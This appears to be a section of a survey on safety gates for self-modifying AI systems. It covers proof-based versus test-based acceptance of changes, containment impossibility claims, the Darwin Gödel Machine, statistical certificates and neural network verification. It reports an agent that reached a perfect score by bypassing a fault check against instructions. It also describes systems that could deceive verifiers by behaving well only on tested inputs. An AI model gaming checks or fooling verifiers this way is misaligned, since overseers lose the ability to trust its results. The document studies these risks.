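A time limit makes the problem solvable, but for a different score. A program's bounded score is 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. The searcher in Theorem 3 checks at most B proposals and skips any that take too long to generate. It runs each of the others for T steps and returns the first one with a better bounded score than p. This searcher always halts and is sound for the bounded score. It is also weakly complete for that score if the generator produces all B proposals in time.

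The self-referring candidate no longer works. It would have to run the searcher, which takes more than T steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the searcher can calculate them in advance.

Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that act in an environment, if the agent makes a fixed number of moves with limited computation for each. There must be finitely many possible actions and observations, and all probabilities and rewards must be computable fractions. The expected reward is then a finite sum, but it may be too long to compute in practice. With ten possible observations after each of twenty moves, it could have 10^20 terms.

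Even a perfect gate for the bounded score can let the true score fall with every update. Suppose that there are six tasks and a time limit of ten seconds for each. The true score counts all the tasks a version solves, while the bounded score counts only those it solves in time:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | none | 1 to 6 | none | 0 | 6 |
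| p₁ | 1 | 2 to 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 5 and 6 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 1 to 3 | none | 4 to 6 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task and stops solving another that the previous version solved slowly. The gate accepts all three updates because the bounded score rises each time. Requiring that no single task gets worse would not help, because the gate already counts a slow answer as a failure. With 2k tasks, k such updates raise the bounded score from 0 to k and lower the true score from 2k to k. Nobody is trying to deceive the gate, and none of the programs refers to it.

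A longer time limit would expose the loss. If the slow answers take eleven seconds, a test with a twenty-second limit would give the four versions scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend occasional tests with a larger budget. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapts to the test schedule.

### What a proof checker gives up

Theorem 1 rules out only a gate that is both sound and complete. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete. A gate that requires a proof always halts because it checks only the proof it receives. It is sound if its logic and checker are sound, and in that case it must be incomplete.

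For example, suppose a patch for the spending agent makes purchases as before but also checks every possible proof in U's logic, one after another. If it finds a proof that it obeys the cap, it spends 150 units. If such a proof existed, the patch would eventually find it and break the cap, so the logic would have proved something false. If the logic is sound, no such proof exists, so the patch obeys the cap forever but U can never accept it.

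U must miss infinitely many safe patches. A program could list every patch that U could ever accept by going through all proofs in turn. But no program can list every patch that obeys the cap. A program can list the patches that break the cap by running every patch for longer and longer, so if another program could list those that obey it, the two lists together would decide the property, contradicting Rice's theorem. U's list must therefore leave out some safe patches. If it left out only finitely many, adding them would give a complete list, which is impossible.

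Moser and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their simple score, where the hard part is proving that the current version, p, scores 0, because this can require proving that p will run forever. Once someone has proved that p scores 0, any better version q is easy to verify, because the record of the run in which q outputs 1 proves that it is better.

### Claims that nobody can verify a general AI system

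*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) draws a much stronger conclusion from the same mathematics. It uses the construction from the proof of Rice's theorem, with harming people in place of overspending, to show that no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether running the program would harm anyone. Assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, the paper concludes that total containment is impossible in principle. The Max Planck Society titled its press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

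Alfonseca and colleagues include completeness in their definition of containment. The control strategy must stop the machine when it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise. Without the second requirement, the impossibility result no longer holds, because a box that never runs anything is safe. They say that even in the best case there will be a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful, but a sound gate can limit its errors to refusing harmless programs.

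*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes a related objection. Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. People have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Designers could also build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that the restrictions needed for verification would make a system useless against problems such as epidemics and climate change. This may be true, but it does not follow from their theorem.

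A system may be able to run arbitrary programs and still have provable properties. Suppose the spending agent can run any code in an isolated part of memory, but every purchase must pass the test `p ≤ left`. The proof that the agent obeys the cap doesn't depend on what that code does. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably, but a system that is unpredictable in most ways can still have a proven limit on its spending.

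Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to self-modification, which he represents as a function Φ that turns each version x of a system into its successor Φ(x). He proves under certain assumptions that no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) both have a property P or both lack it. He concludes that a lasting certificate of safety is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he takes to exclude any truly general AI.

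The theorem assumes, among other things, that Φ turns at least one program with P into a program without it. An update rule like U is designed to prevent this. If P is the spending agent's full inductive property, every version that has P installs only successors that also have it, so the theorem does not apply. The agent's behaviour can still change, for example as it installs better ways of comparing prices. Gumbau Mezquita notes that his theorem may not apply if designers allow only certain transformations, which would reduce the system's capacity for self-improvement.

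His conclusion does not follow even where the theorem applies, as his own example shows. In it, P is "gives an answer for every input", and Φ removes every answer except the one for input 0. A version that has P therefore always loses it at the next step, and anyone who knows that the current version has P can predict this without calculation. Whether the current version has P is undecidable, but premise 2 already requires someone to have established this.

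Gumbau Mezquita also shows that a system can deceive any verifier that checks only its behaviour on finitely many inputs, by behaving well on those inputs and badly on others. This is a problem for testing, but a proof checker works from the code, and the proof about the division loop covered infinitely many inputs. He further argues that only another general AI could adequately supervise a general AI, and that each supervisor would need its own supervisor, without end. Proof-carrying code avoids this regress because a small fixed program can check a proof that only a very capable system could have found.

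### Building only from provable parts

Designers can also avoid having to judge arbitrary programs. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose starting from a finite set of components that provably have the required property and combining them only by operations that provably preserve it. This gives infinitely many systems, all with the property. The operations must preserve the property because a combination can lack it even when every component has it. For example, two buyers that each spend at most 100 units could together exceed that cap when run side by side, unless they share a budget.

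One of their constructions is a filter, in which a judge function checks each output of an AI model and replaces any that it rejects with an acceptable default. If the model and the judge always halt, the combined system always produces output that the judge accepts, whatever the model does. The spending agent's test `p ≤ left` works like this, with "buy nothing" as the default. Melo and colleagues say that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge, which brings back premise 1. Some tasks may also have no safe default, since an autopilot, for example, cannot do nothing in the middle of a flight.

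The guarantee can fail when an agent runs the model in a loop. A judge that checks each purchase separately would allow two purchases of 60 units each, even if their total exceeds the limit, and a loop that never ends may never produce a final output to judge. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to reach a final state after a limited number of steps, for example by using a counter. A self-modifying system would have to pass on the counter at each handover, as it does with `spent`.

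The claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable holds only if the set of possible inputs is also finite. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program M for n steps, and spend 150 units, which is over its budget, if M has halted by then. This program always halts, but deciding whether it overspends for some n means deciding whether M ever halts. If all inputs have L bits, checking all 2^L of them is possible in principle, but for L = 100 there are about 10^30 inputs.

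Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite machine gives no information about the machines it might turn into. This is a good objection to exhaustive checking, but an inductive proof can cover all of those machines. Melo and colleagues claim only that halting makes it decidable whether a system is aligned, and a system that halts may still be misaligned.

### How much rejection a useful system can bear

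Incompleteness matters little for the spending cap. If a patch obeys the cap but has no proof, adding the test `p ≤ left` before each purchase makes the proof easy. The test never blocks anything, because the patch never tries to overspend, so the patch buys the same things as before, apart from a slight delay. Every safe way of buying things therefore has at least one version that U can accept. The same method works for other safety properties if the program can detect a breach just before it happens and has something safe to do instead. It does not work for noninterference, which compares two possible runs, or for the claim that a new version is better than the old one.

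For those properties, how much the system loses depends on which changes the gate rejects. If the gate rejected nine out of ten good changes at random, the system would need ten times as many proposals to make the same progress, which might be acceptable if proposals are easy to generate. But the gate would probably reject changes that are hard to explain most often, and these could include some of the most valuable ones.

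Nobody seems to have measured this loss for a self-modifying AI system. The Vero benchmark, where the best agent failed on about 37% of the projects, is only a rough comparison because it measures how well current agents write code and find proofs, not how many correct programs have no proof.

The longest practical experience comes from Linux's eBPF verifier, which rejects any program it cannot show to be safe. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) describes 72 code changes that developers made because the verifier had rejected a safe program. In 27 of them, the developers broke a large program into smaller ones. The developers of BMC had to split their code into seven programs. A rejection can also depend on how a compiler translates the code. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives the example of a correct program that does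 little more than add one to a number. The verifier rejects it when the compiler's optimisations are off.

Better analysis can remove some of these rejections. In *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026), the standard verifier rejected all five safe test programs because it examined branches that can never run. An improved version accepted them. Both verifiers accepted all 2,229 configurations from the networking project Cilium, but Cilium's developers had presumably already adapted their code to the verifier, so this result does not show how often the verifier rejects a first attempt. The 72 changes do not give a rejection rate either, because they leave out programs that passed at once and those that developers abandoned.

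Proofs can reduce the number of rejections further. With *bpf*, a set of Linux patches proposed in 2025, the kernel works out what condition would let a stalled analysis continue. A program outside the kernel then searches for a proof of this condition, and the kernel checks it. According to *Keel* (2026), this project and a similar one have shown that such proofs can allow the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs that it previously rejected. But the work on *Keel* also uncovered 13 bugs in the new proof checking, some of which could let unsafe programs into the kernel. For some proof steps, the checker accepted whatever conclusion the sender supplied.

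## Accepting changes on proof or on test results

The Linux kernel checks whether an eBPF program is safe, but not whether it is useful. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to prove that a change is worth making, which is usually much harder than proving that it is safe. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version of the machine was feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the Darwin Gödel Machine then replaced proofs with tests.

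### What a Gödel machine has to prove

A Gödel machine runs once, for T time steps. Its memory holds the problem solver, the proof searcher, a clock, the latest inputs and the machine's outputs. The searcher looks for a rewriting program called `switchprog`.

The searcher looks for proofs by trying out short programs called proof techniques. These programs can change the current proof only through six instructions, such as "add this axiom" or "apply this rule", and none of the six can add an invalid line. The kernel of an LCF-style prover gives the same protection. One of the six instructions reads part of the memory and adds the contents to the proof as a time-stamped fact, so the machine can reason from its own observations.

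Let u be the utility, typically the expected reward up to step T. Before the machine may run `switchprog`, it needs a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

```
u(memory at t₁ with switchbit = 1)  >  u(memory at t₁ with switchbit = 0)
```

If `switchbit` is 1, the machine hands control to `switchprog` at step t₁. If it is 0, the machine keeps its current program and continues searching for other rewrites. The theorem refers to a step slightly in the future because acting on a proof takes time.

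The right-hand side covers everything the unchanged machine might do later, including finding a better rewrite, so the inequality would be false if waiting were worth more. Schmidhuber therefore calls every accepted rewrite globally optimal. However, the comparison covers only what the current machine would go on to find, so a far better program that its searcher would never reach does not count against the rewrite. His theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which is not quite enough. A consistent theory can prove false statements, as the theory F did, and a false inequality could justify a harmful rewrite.

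The search could take far too long. The initial searcher gives each proof technique a share of the time that shrinks with every instruction. If there are ten possible instructions, a technique of twenty instructions gets about one part in 10^20 of the time. A proof that this technique would produce in one second could then take the searcher three trillion years. Schmidhuber calls the method optimal in order because this slowdown factor does not depend on how hard the problem is. The machine may replace its searcher with a faster one, but the old searcher must first find the proof that justifies the replacement.

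### Why benefit is harder to prove than a kept property

Suppose a patch makes the spending agent compare prices at more shops. A proof that the agent still obeys its cap only has to show that the test `p ≤ left` still comes before every purchase. A proof that the patch is beneficial in Schmidhuber's sense needs axioms about shops, prices and the value of the agent's time. It must show from these axioms that the expected savings over the agent's remaining life exceed the costs, and that waiting for another patch would not give a better result.

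Some cases are easy, since the machine only has to show which of the two utilities is larger, not calculate them. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes negligible time to install compared with the machine's lifetime. He also describes a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, which allows changes that do no harm but still compares whole futures.

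In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice whether a change to an AI system will be beneficial. For example, an extra tool for testing code might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the task and how its language model was trained.

A proof that a change is beneficial does not imply that the change preserves any particular property. The Gödel machine may delete its own proof searcher if it proves that doing so would raise its expected reward. Its utility function accounts for the consequences, but the strict update rule of premise 3 no longer applies after the deletion. Such a machine would protect a spending cap only to the extent that breaking it lowered the expected reward.

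### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues' system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The language model stays fixed. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. This agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a new agent. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

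A new version does not have to be better than its parent. In the line that led to the best agent, two versions scored lower than their parents. The only property that every archived version must keep is the ability to edit code, and the system tests for this with ten tasks. Agents that pass go on to larger sets of tasks, up to 200 for the strongest.

A run of 80 rounds took about two weeks. On tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the score rose from 20.0% for the first agent to 50.0% for the best one. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a sample of 50 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Part of this difference probably comes from selection, since the agent that does best on a small sample is likely to owe its score partly to luck.

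Most of the improvement seems to be real, though. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent solved 19.0%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which wasn't used in its development. Both the archive and the self-modification helped. When the original agent made all the changes, the gains soon tapered off, and when the system kept only the latest agent, one bad change made later improvements harder.

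Zhang and colleagues also report a separate experiment in which one agent reached a perfect score by bypassing the check for a fault, against instructions, instead of fixing the fault. A byte comparison like the one that protects the update rule U could have prevented this only if the designers had put the relevant code in the protected section. The agents could not alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

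Related systems differ in what guides their search and in how much they can edit. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's clade (an ancestor and all its descendants) is. This is closer to Schmidhuber's utility, which also counts what later rewrites achieve. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. As more of a system becomes editable, its safety depends more on the parts that remain fixed.

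### How errors add up over a million changes

A test-based gate with a constant error rate accumulates mistakes, but the gate can become stricter over time. If its error rates over all future changes add up to a finite number, the chance that it never makes a mistake stays above zero. However, a stricter gate also rejects more good changes.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies this trade-off. The work is a single-author preprint, and most of its experiments are in a companion paper by the same author. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and aₙ the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens asks for both of these:

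```
δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + ...   is finite      (limited risk)
a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + ...   is infinite    (improvement never ends)
```

He calls accepted safe changes improvements, although a safe change may improve nothing.

His first theorem concerns gates that reduce each change to a few measured features and classify it from those. It assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that a gate cannot accept any safe changes without some chance of accepting unsafe ones. A standard inequality then gives

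```
aₙ  ≤  C · δₙ^β        with β between 0 and 1
```

where C and β depend on how much the two groups differ. As the risk goes to zero, so does the chance of accepting a safe change.

For example, suppose the only feature is a score that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for unsafe changes and on 1 for safe ones. Scrivens calls the distance between the centres, here 1, the separation. The inequality then holds with C = 2.72 and β = 2/3. If the gate allows a risk of δₙ = 1/n², then aₙ is at most 2.72/n^(4/3). These bounds add up to less than 10 over all n, so even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than ten on average, however long it ran.

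The theorem applies only if the risk falls at least as fast as a power law, c/n^p with p above 1. A schedule such as 1/(n·ln²n) falls more slowly but still has a finite sum. Scrivens acknowledges that under such a schedule the best classifier can meet both conditions by accepting safe changes forever, but less and less often. He therefore adds a result for runs of limited length.

With a million changes, a separation of 1, and risks that add up to 1, the best plan is to allow each change a risk of one in a million, which puts the threshold at a score of 4.75. A safe change reaches this score only if it lies 3.75 standard deviations above its own average. The probability of that is 0.0000872, so the gate would accept about 87 out of a million safe changes. A total risk of 1 is not particularly strict either, because if all the changes were unsafe, the gate would have a 63% chance of accepting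 at least one.

Scrivens compares the 87 with about 500,000 for a gate based on proof, a figure that assumes half of all safe changes pass. In his own tests 35.2% and 28.6% passed, which would give 352,000 and 286,000. Both are still thousands of times more than 87, but the 87 depends heavily on the separation. At a separation of 0.1, slightly more than Scrivens reports for three real systems, the classifier would accept one or two changes in a million. At 5 it would accept about 597,000, which is more than his 500,000 for the gate based on proof.

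### What the GPT-2 test established

Scrivens' proof-based gate starts from a version shown to be safe and accepts any version whose parameters are close enough to it. Suppose some quantity can change by m before the system becomes unsafe, and moving the parameters by a distance of 1 changes that quantity by at most L. Then every version within a distance of m/L from the starting version is safe. Like any sound gate, this one never accepts an unsafe version, by definition. The hard part is finding a valid value of L.

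The largest test in the preprint used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Scrivens added 147,456 adjustable parameters and trained them briefly on Wikipedia text. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after this training. The test therefore measured whether the model still worked, not whether it could harm people. All fifty random changes inside the permitted distance were safe, and eight of a hundred larger ones were not.

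The guarantee for GPT-2 depends on an estimated L. Scrivens measured how perplexity changed in 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five for safety, but perplexity might change even more in a direction he didn't test. He calculated bounds, which don't need this estimate, only for systems of up to 17,408 parameters. Without a valid L, fifty successes out of fifty are only a test result, compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

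The estimate of L may also fail at larger distances. With m = 16.31 and L = 0.168, the permitted distance would be 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the length of the parameter vector. If any of the eight unsafe changes lay closer than 97, the estimated L does not hold out to that distance, and only the cap kept the gate from accepting those changes.

The figure of 500,000 also counts every accepted change as progress, even though all the accepted versions lie close to the same starting point. For four network designs with calculated bounds, about 2 to 12 training steps fitted within the permitted distance. Going further requires showing that a new starting point is safe.

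Scrivens concludes that safety gates should rely on verification rather than classification. But the distance test is a yes-or-no rule, and a classifier could apply it by using distance as a feature. The proof establishes that no version within the permitted distance is unsafe. The safe and unsafe groups therefore do not overlap there, which is why the inequality does not limit the rule.

### Longer tests and a budget for errors

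The figure of 87 assumes that the evidence about each change is equally weak, but a gate can often collect more evidence. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof of benefit with a statistical certificate. The current version and the candidate attempt the same randomly chosen tasks, and the gate in effect bets on the candidate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and might stake half its current wealth on each task. A task that only the candidate solves multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a task that only the current version solves halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged.

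If the candidate is no better on average, these bets do not make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. The gate can therefore check the results after every task and stop at any time, which is what "anytime-valid" means. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone checks it repeatedly and stops when the result is favourable.

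To limit errors over the whole run, the gate divides a total error budget, say 5%, among all its attempts. The kth attempt can get 5%/(k(k+1)), and these shares add up to 5%. On the first attempt α is 2.5%, so the wealth must reach 40, which takes at least ten wins. On the tenth it must reach 2,200, which takes at least nineteen wins. The chance of accepting even one change that does not raise the average score is then at most 5%, over an unlimited number of attempts. This assumes that the tasks are properly random and that no candidate can alter the gate, its data or its record of the budget.

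The smaller shares do not require much more testing. For the gate to have a 90% chance of accepting a change that raises the average score by 0.1, Wu and colleagues' formula for a simpler test of fixed length gives about 3,700 tasks on the tenth attempt and 9,900 on the millionth. The size of the gain matters far more, because a gain of 0.001 needs 10,000 times as many tasks as a gain of 0.1. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.1 at most ten times, so an endless series of improvements on one fixed score has to consist of ever smaller gains, which take more and more tasks to confirm.

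If the strength of the evidence has a fixed limit, improvement eventually stops, much as in Scrivens' first theorem. Suppose no test result is more than 1,000 times as likely for a good change as for a useless one. The chance of accepting a change is at most 1,000 times its α, so with a total budget of 5% the gate accepts at most 50 changes on average. Wu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind and note that stronger evidence for later attempts can avoid this limit.

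One of their experiments tested changes to the settings of a numerical integration method. A gate that relied on eight trial tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The gate with certificates made no such mistake and finished with slightly better settings, but it needed about nine times as many tests. A simpler gate, which allowed every attempt an error rate of 5%, did just as well with fewer tests. The lifetime budget therefore had no measurable advantage here, although only it guarantees anything about the whole run.

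They also tried the method, with a fixed-length test, on a network that classifies images. The gate accepted a change that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points. It then rejected a change that had seemed to gain 0.4 points during development, because on 25,000 fresh draws, the candidate was right where the current version was wrong 401 times, and the reverse happened 405 times. Each test took about half a minute, compared with four hours of training in total.

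A certificate of this kind covers only an average. A patch that finds slightly better prices but empties the account once in a million purchases would probably pass, and Wu and colleagues say that their result does not limit catastrophic losses. A proof that the patch obeys the cap covers every purchase.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on this gate. The language model stays fixed, and the agent can change only the program around the model and how it chooses among short strategy instructions. For a change to that program, the gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a conservative lower estimate of the gain. It reduces this estimate further because an agent's changes also affect the data used to test them. If the evidence is too weak, it keeps the old version. The kth attempt's share of the error budget falls roughly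 as 1/(k·ln²k), a slow schedule of the kind that Scrivens' first theorem does not cover.

The gate accepts a change if the estimate is no lower than a small negative tolerance, so it could let slight losses through. Medical statisticians call this danger bio-creep. If a regulator approves every update that is not noticeably worse than the last, a hundred updates that each lose 0.1 points can add up to a loss of 10 points.

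Sengupta does not claim that the whole design is safe. The theorems behind its parts mostly assume that the tasks and the judge come from outside the agent, but this agent influences both. On 52 SWE-bench tasks, the number solved rose from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another, in single runs. The gate for program changes was off in these runs to save time, so the gains are not evidence that the gate works.

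### Improvements that destroy the ability to learn

A self-modification can be harmful despite a correct proof of its benefit if the proof covers too short a period. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies an agent that modifies itself only when it has a formal proof of an immediate gain in utility. Utility here can include how well the agent fits the limited data it has seen. Such an agent can make changes that meet this condition but leave it unable to learn reliably.

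In their example, the agent sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. It may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this increases its utility. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labelling of ten points, even one decided by coin tosses, so a perfect fit to ten examples is no evidence that it will classify an eleventh correctly. The VC dimension of a family of rules, the usual measure of its capacity, is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For these polynomials, it is one more than the degree. If each increase in degree looks beneficial on the data at hand, the capacity can grow without limit.

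Wang and colleagues prove that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of the whole set of rules it could reach by modifying itself. The guarantee is that, given enough random examples from any source, the agent will come close to the best rule available to it. Limiting the capacity of each family of rules separately is not enough, because a family with just one rule has a capacity of zero, yet an agent that can switch to any such family can reach every rule. Changing only the learning algorithm is harmless in this respect, because it affects how the agent searches a family without changing which rules the family contains.

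Their remedy is a gate that accepts a change only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of training data. A proof-based gate could easily enforce the cap, because in the example it is just a limit on the degree, and checking it requires no prediction about the world. The evidence that a change improves results still has to come from tests.

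The theorem assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, but an agent that influences its own data may not have such a source. The guarantee also covers even the worst possible source, so an agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well from the data it encounters.

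## Proofs about neural networks whose weights change

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Sengupta's agent change the code around a language model but not the model itself. Requiring a proof before accepting a change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would require proofs about neural networks, which are much harder to get than proofs about ordinary code.

Ordinary software has parts with separate jobs. In the xv6 kernel, one function allocates memory and another writes to the disk, so people can specify each function, prove it correct and combine the proofs. A trained network is a single long calculation with millions or billions of parameters. Nobody decided what an individual neuron should do, so there is no specification to check the neuron against.

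The property is also hard to write down. Stating formally that "the car brakes for pedestrians" requires a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. No one has such a definition, and if one existed, it could replace the network. Researchers therefore often prove local robustness instead. They take one image that the network classifies correctly and prove that changing each pixel by up to a small amount ε leaves the classification the same. This property is precise, but it covers only that image and its near neighbours.

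### Carrying an interval through a network

Suppose the spending agent scales its bids by a number y, which a tiny network calculates from an input x between 0 and 1. The agent's owner wants a proof that y never exceeds 2. The network has two hidden neurons, p and q, and one output neuron. ReLU, a common step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

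```
p = ReLU(2x)
q = ReLU(x)
y = p − q
```

Interval bound propagation passes the whole range of inputs through the network at once. If x lies between 0 and 1, then p lies between 0 and 2 and q lies between 0 and 1. Since y = p − q, y is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. These few calculations prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

The bounds are loose, because y is in fact equal to x and never leaves the range from 0 to 1. For p to be 2, x must be 1, and for q to be 0, x must be 0. The method forgets that both neurons depend on the same x. If y becomes the input to a second copy of the network, the second calculation starts from the loose range and loosens it further:

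| Copies in a row | Proved range of the output | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −2 to 4 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | −4 to 8 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 | −512 to 1,024 | 0 to 1 |

With two copies, the owner can no longer prove that the output stays below 2, although it does.

One remedy is to split the inputs into smaller ranges and treat each separately. With a hundred pieces, the proved range for a single copy shrinks to between −0.01 and 1.01. But a network with five inputs would need 100^5 pieces, or ten billion, to divide every input as finely. Another remedy is to track each value as a formula in x instead of as plain numbers. Since x is never negative, p is exactly 2x and q is exactly x, so y comes out as x at any depth. The result is exact here because no ReLU ever receives a negative number. If a neuron's input could have either sign, the verifier must use an approximate formula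 or consider both cases, and n such neurons can produce 2^n combinations.

### The 2025 verification competition

The strongest tools combine formulas of this kind with case splitting, and run on graphics processors. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, compare seven tools on 25 sets of problems. For each problem, a tool has a limited time to prove a property of a network or to find an input that violates it. Some of the networks were:

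| Problem set | Parameters | What the tool must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Cersyve, control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | a safety certificate is valid in every state |
| SafeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | every point in a box around a sentence gets the right class |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | ten rules about which turn to advise |
| ViT, small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | local robustness, with ε = 1/255 |
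| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | local robustness |
| VGGNet16, image classification | 138 million | robustness to changes in one or more pixels |

In the main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, settled 2,437. The competition's scores compare each tool with the best one, so they do not show what share of all problems a tool solved. That share would be hard to interpret anyway, because the people who proposed the problems often removed those that an older method could already prove.

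Cersyve is closest to what a self-modifying system needs. Part of the property is that if the certificate marks a state as safe, the next state is safe too, which makes it an inductive invariant over the whole range of states and not just near a few examples. But a state in these tasks consists of only two to six numbers. SafeNLP concerns language, but its proofs start after a separate language model has turned the sentence into 30 numbers, so they don't cover that model.

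Qwen3-8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 8 billion parameters, nearly 60 times as many as VGGNet16. It has over 100,000 times as many as the image transformers, the networks in the table most like a language model. Those transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. A language model also takes each word it produces back in as input, so a verifier would have to carry bounds through the network hundreds of times to cover one paragraph.

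Verifiers can make mistakes. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, gave 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, NeuralSAT gave five and CORA gave two. Because of rounding, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. A gate that accepted a verifier's answer without checking it would therefore add a large program to its trusted base. Kaulen and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs, which a small checker could then test.

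### Reusing a proof after training

Every training step changes the weights, and a proof about the old weights does not cover the new ones. Suppose fine-tuning (further training on new data) changes the weights in the tiny network from 2 and 1 to 2.1 and 0.9. The output is now 1.2x, which is still well below 2. But interval propagation gives an upper bound of 2.1, so the old argument no longer works.

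Part of a proof may still hold after a network's weights change if the proof recorded bounds on the values passed between layers. Suppose a network has two layers and takes an input x between 0 and 1. An earlier proof showed that the first layer's output lies between 0 and 1.5, and that the second layer turns any number in that range into one below 2. If training changes the first layer to 1.2x, its output lies between 0 and 1.2, which is inside the recorded range, so the second fact still applies without a new proof. If the first layer became 1.6x, its output could leave the recorded range, and the second layer would need a new proof. Chih-Hong Cheng and Rongjie Yan developed conditions of this sort in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), with self-driving cars in mind. The method works only when the recorded bounds are loose enough to contain the new outputs. If training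 changes every layer, the verifier must recheck every layer, though it can check them one at a time.

A verifier can also reuse the way it split an earlier problem into cases. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), Shubham Ugare and co-authors reused the splits from the original network after small changes, such as rounding its weights. This made verification about 2.4 times faster for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for ACAS Xu. The speedup would help a system that updates often, but it doesn't help if the original network was too large to verify.

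A more ambitious approach is to prove the property for a whole range of weights before training starts. In the tiny network, the output is the difference between the two weights times x, so it can never exceed 1.2 if the first weight stays between 1.9 and 2.1 and the second between 0.9 and 1.1. Training can then move the weights within these ranges without a new proof. Maciej Wołczyk and co-authors use such ranges in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another, to limit how much it forgets of earlier tasks. The ranges for each new task must lie inside the previous ones, so the room for learning shrinks. In certified continual learning, Long Pham and Jun Sun instead try to preserve proven properties for as long as possible during retraining. Scrivens' gate for GPT-2 also allowed any weights within a fixed distance, but it relied on an estimated bound.

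### Proofs based on how a network works

None of these methods uses knowledge of what the network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what it has learned from the weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and co-authors trained small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers, then used mechanistic interpretability to write proofs about them. Four numbers with 64 possible values each give about 16.8 million inputs. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, but each additional number multiplies the work by 64.

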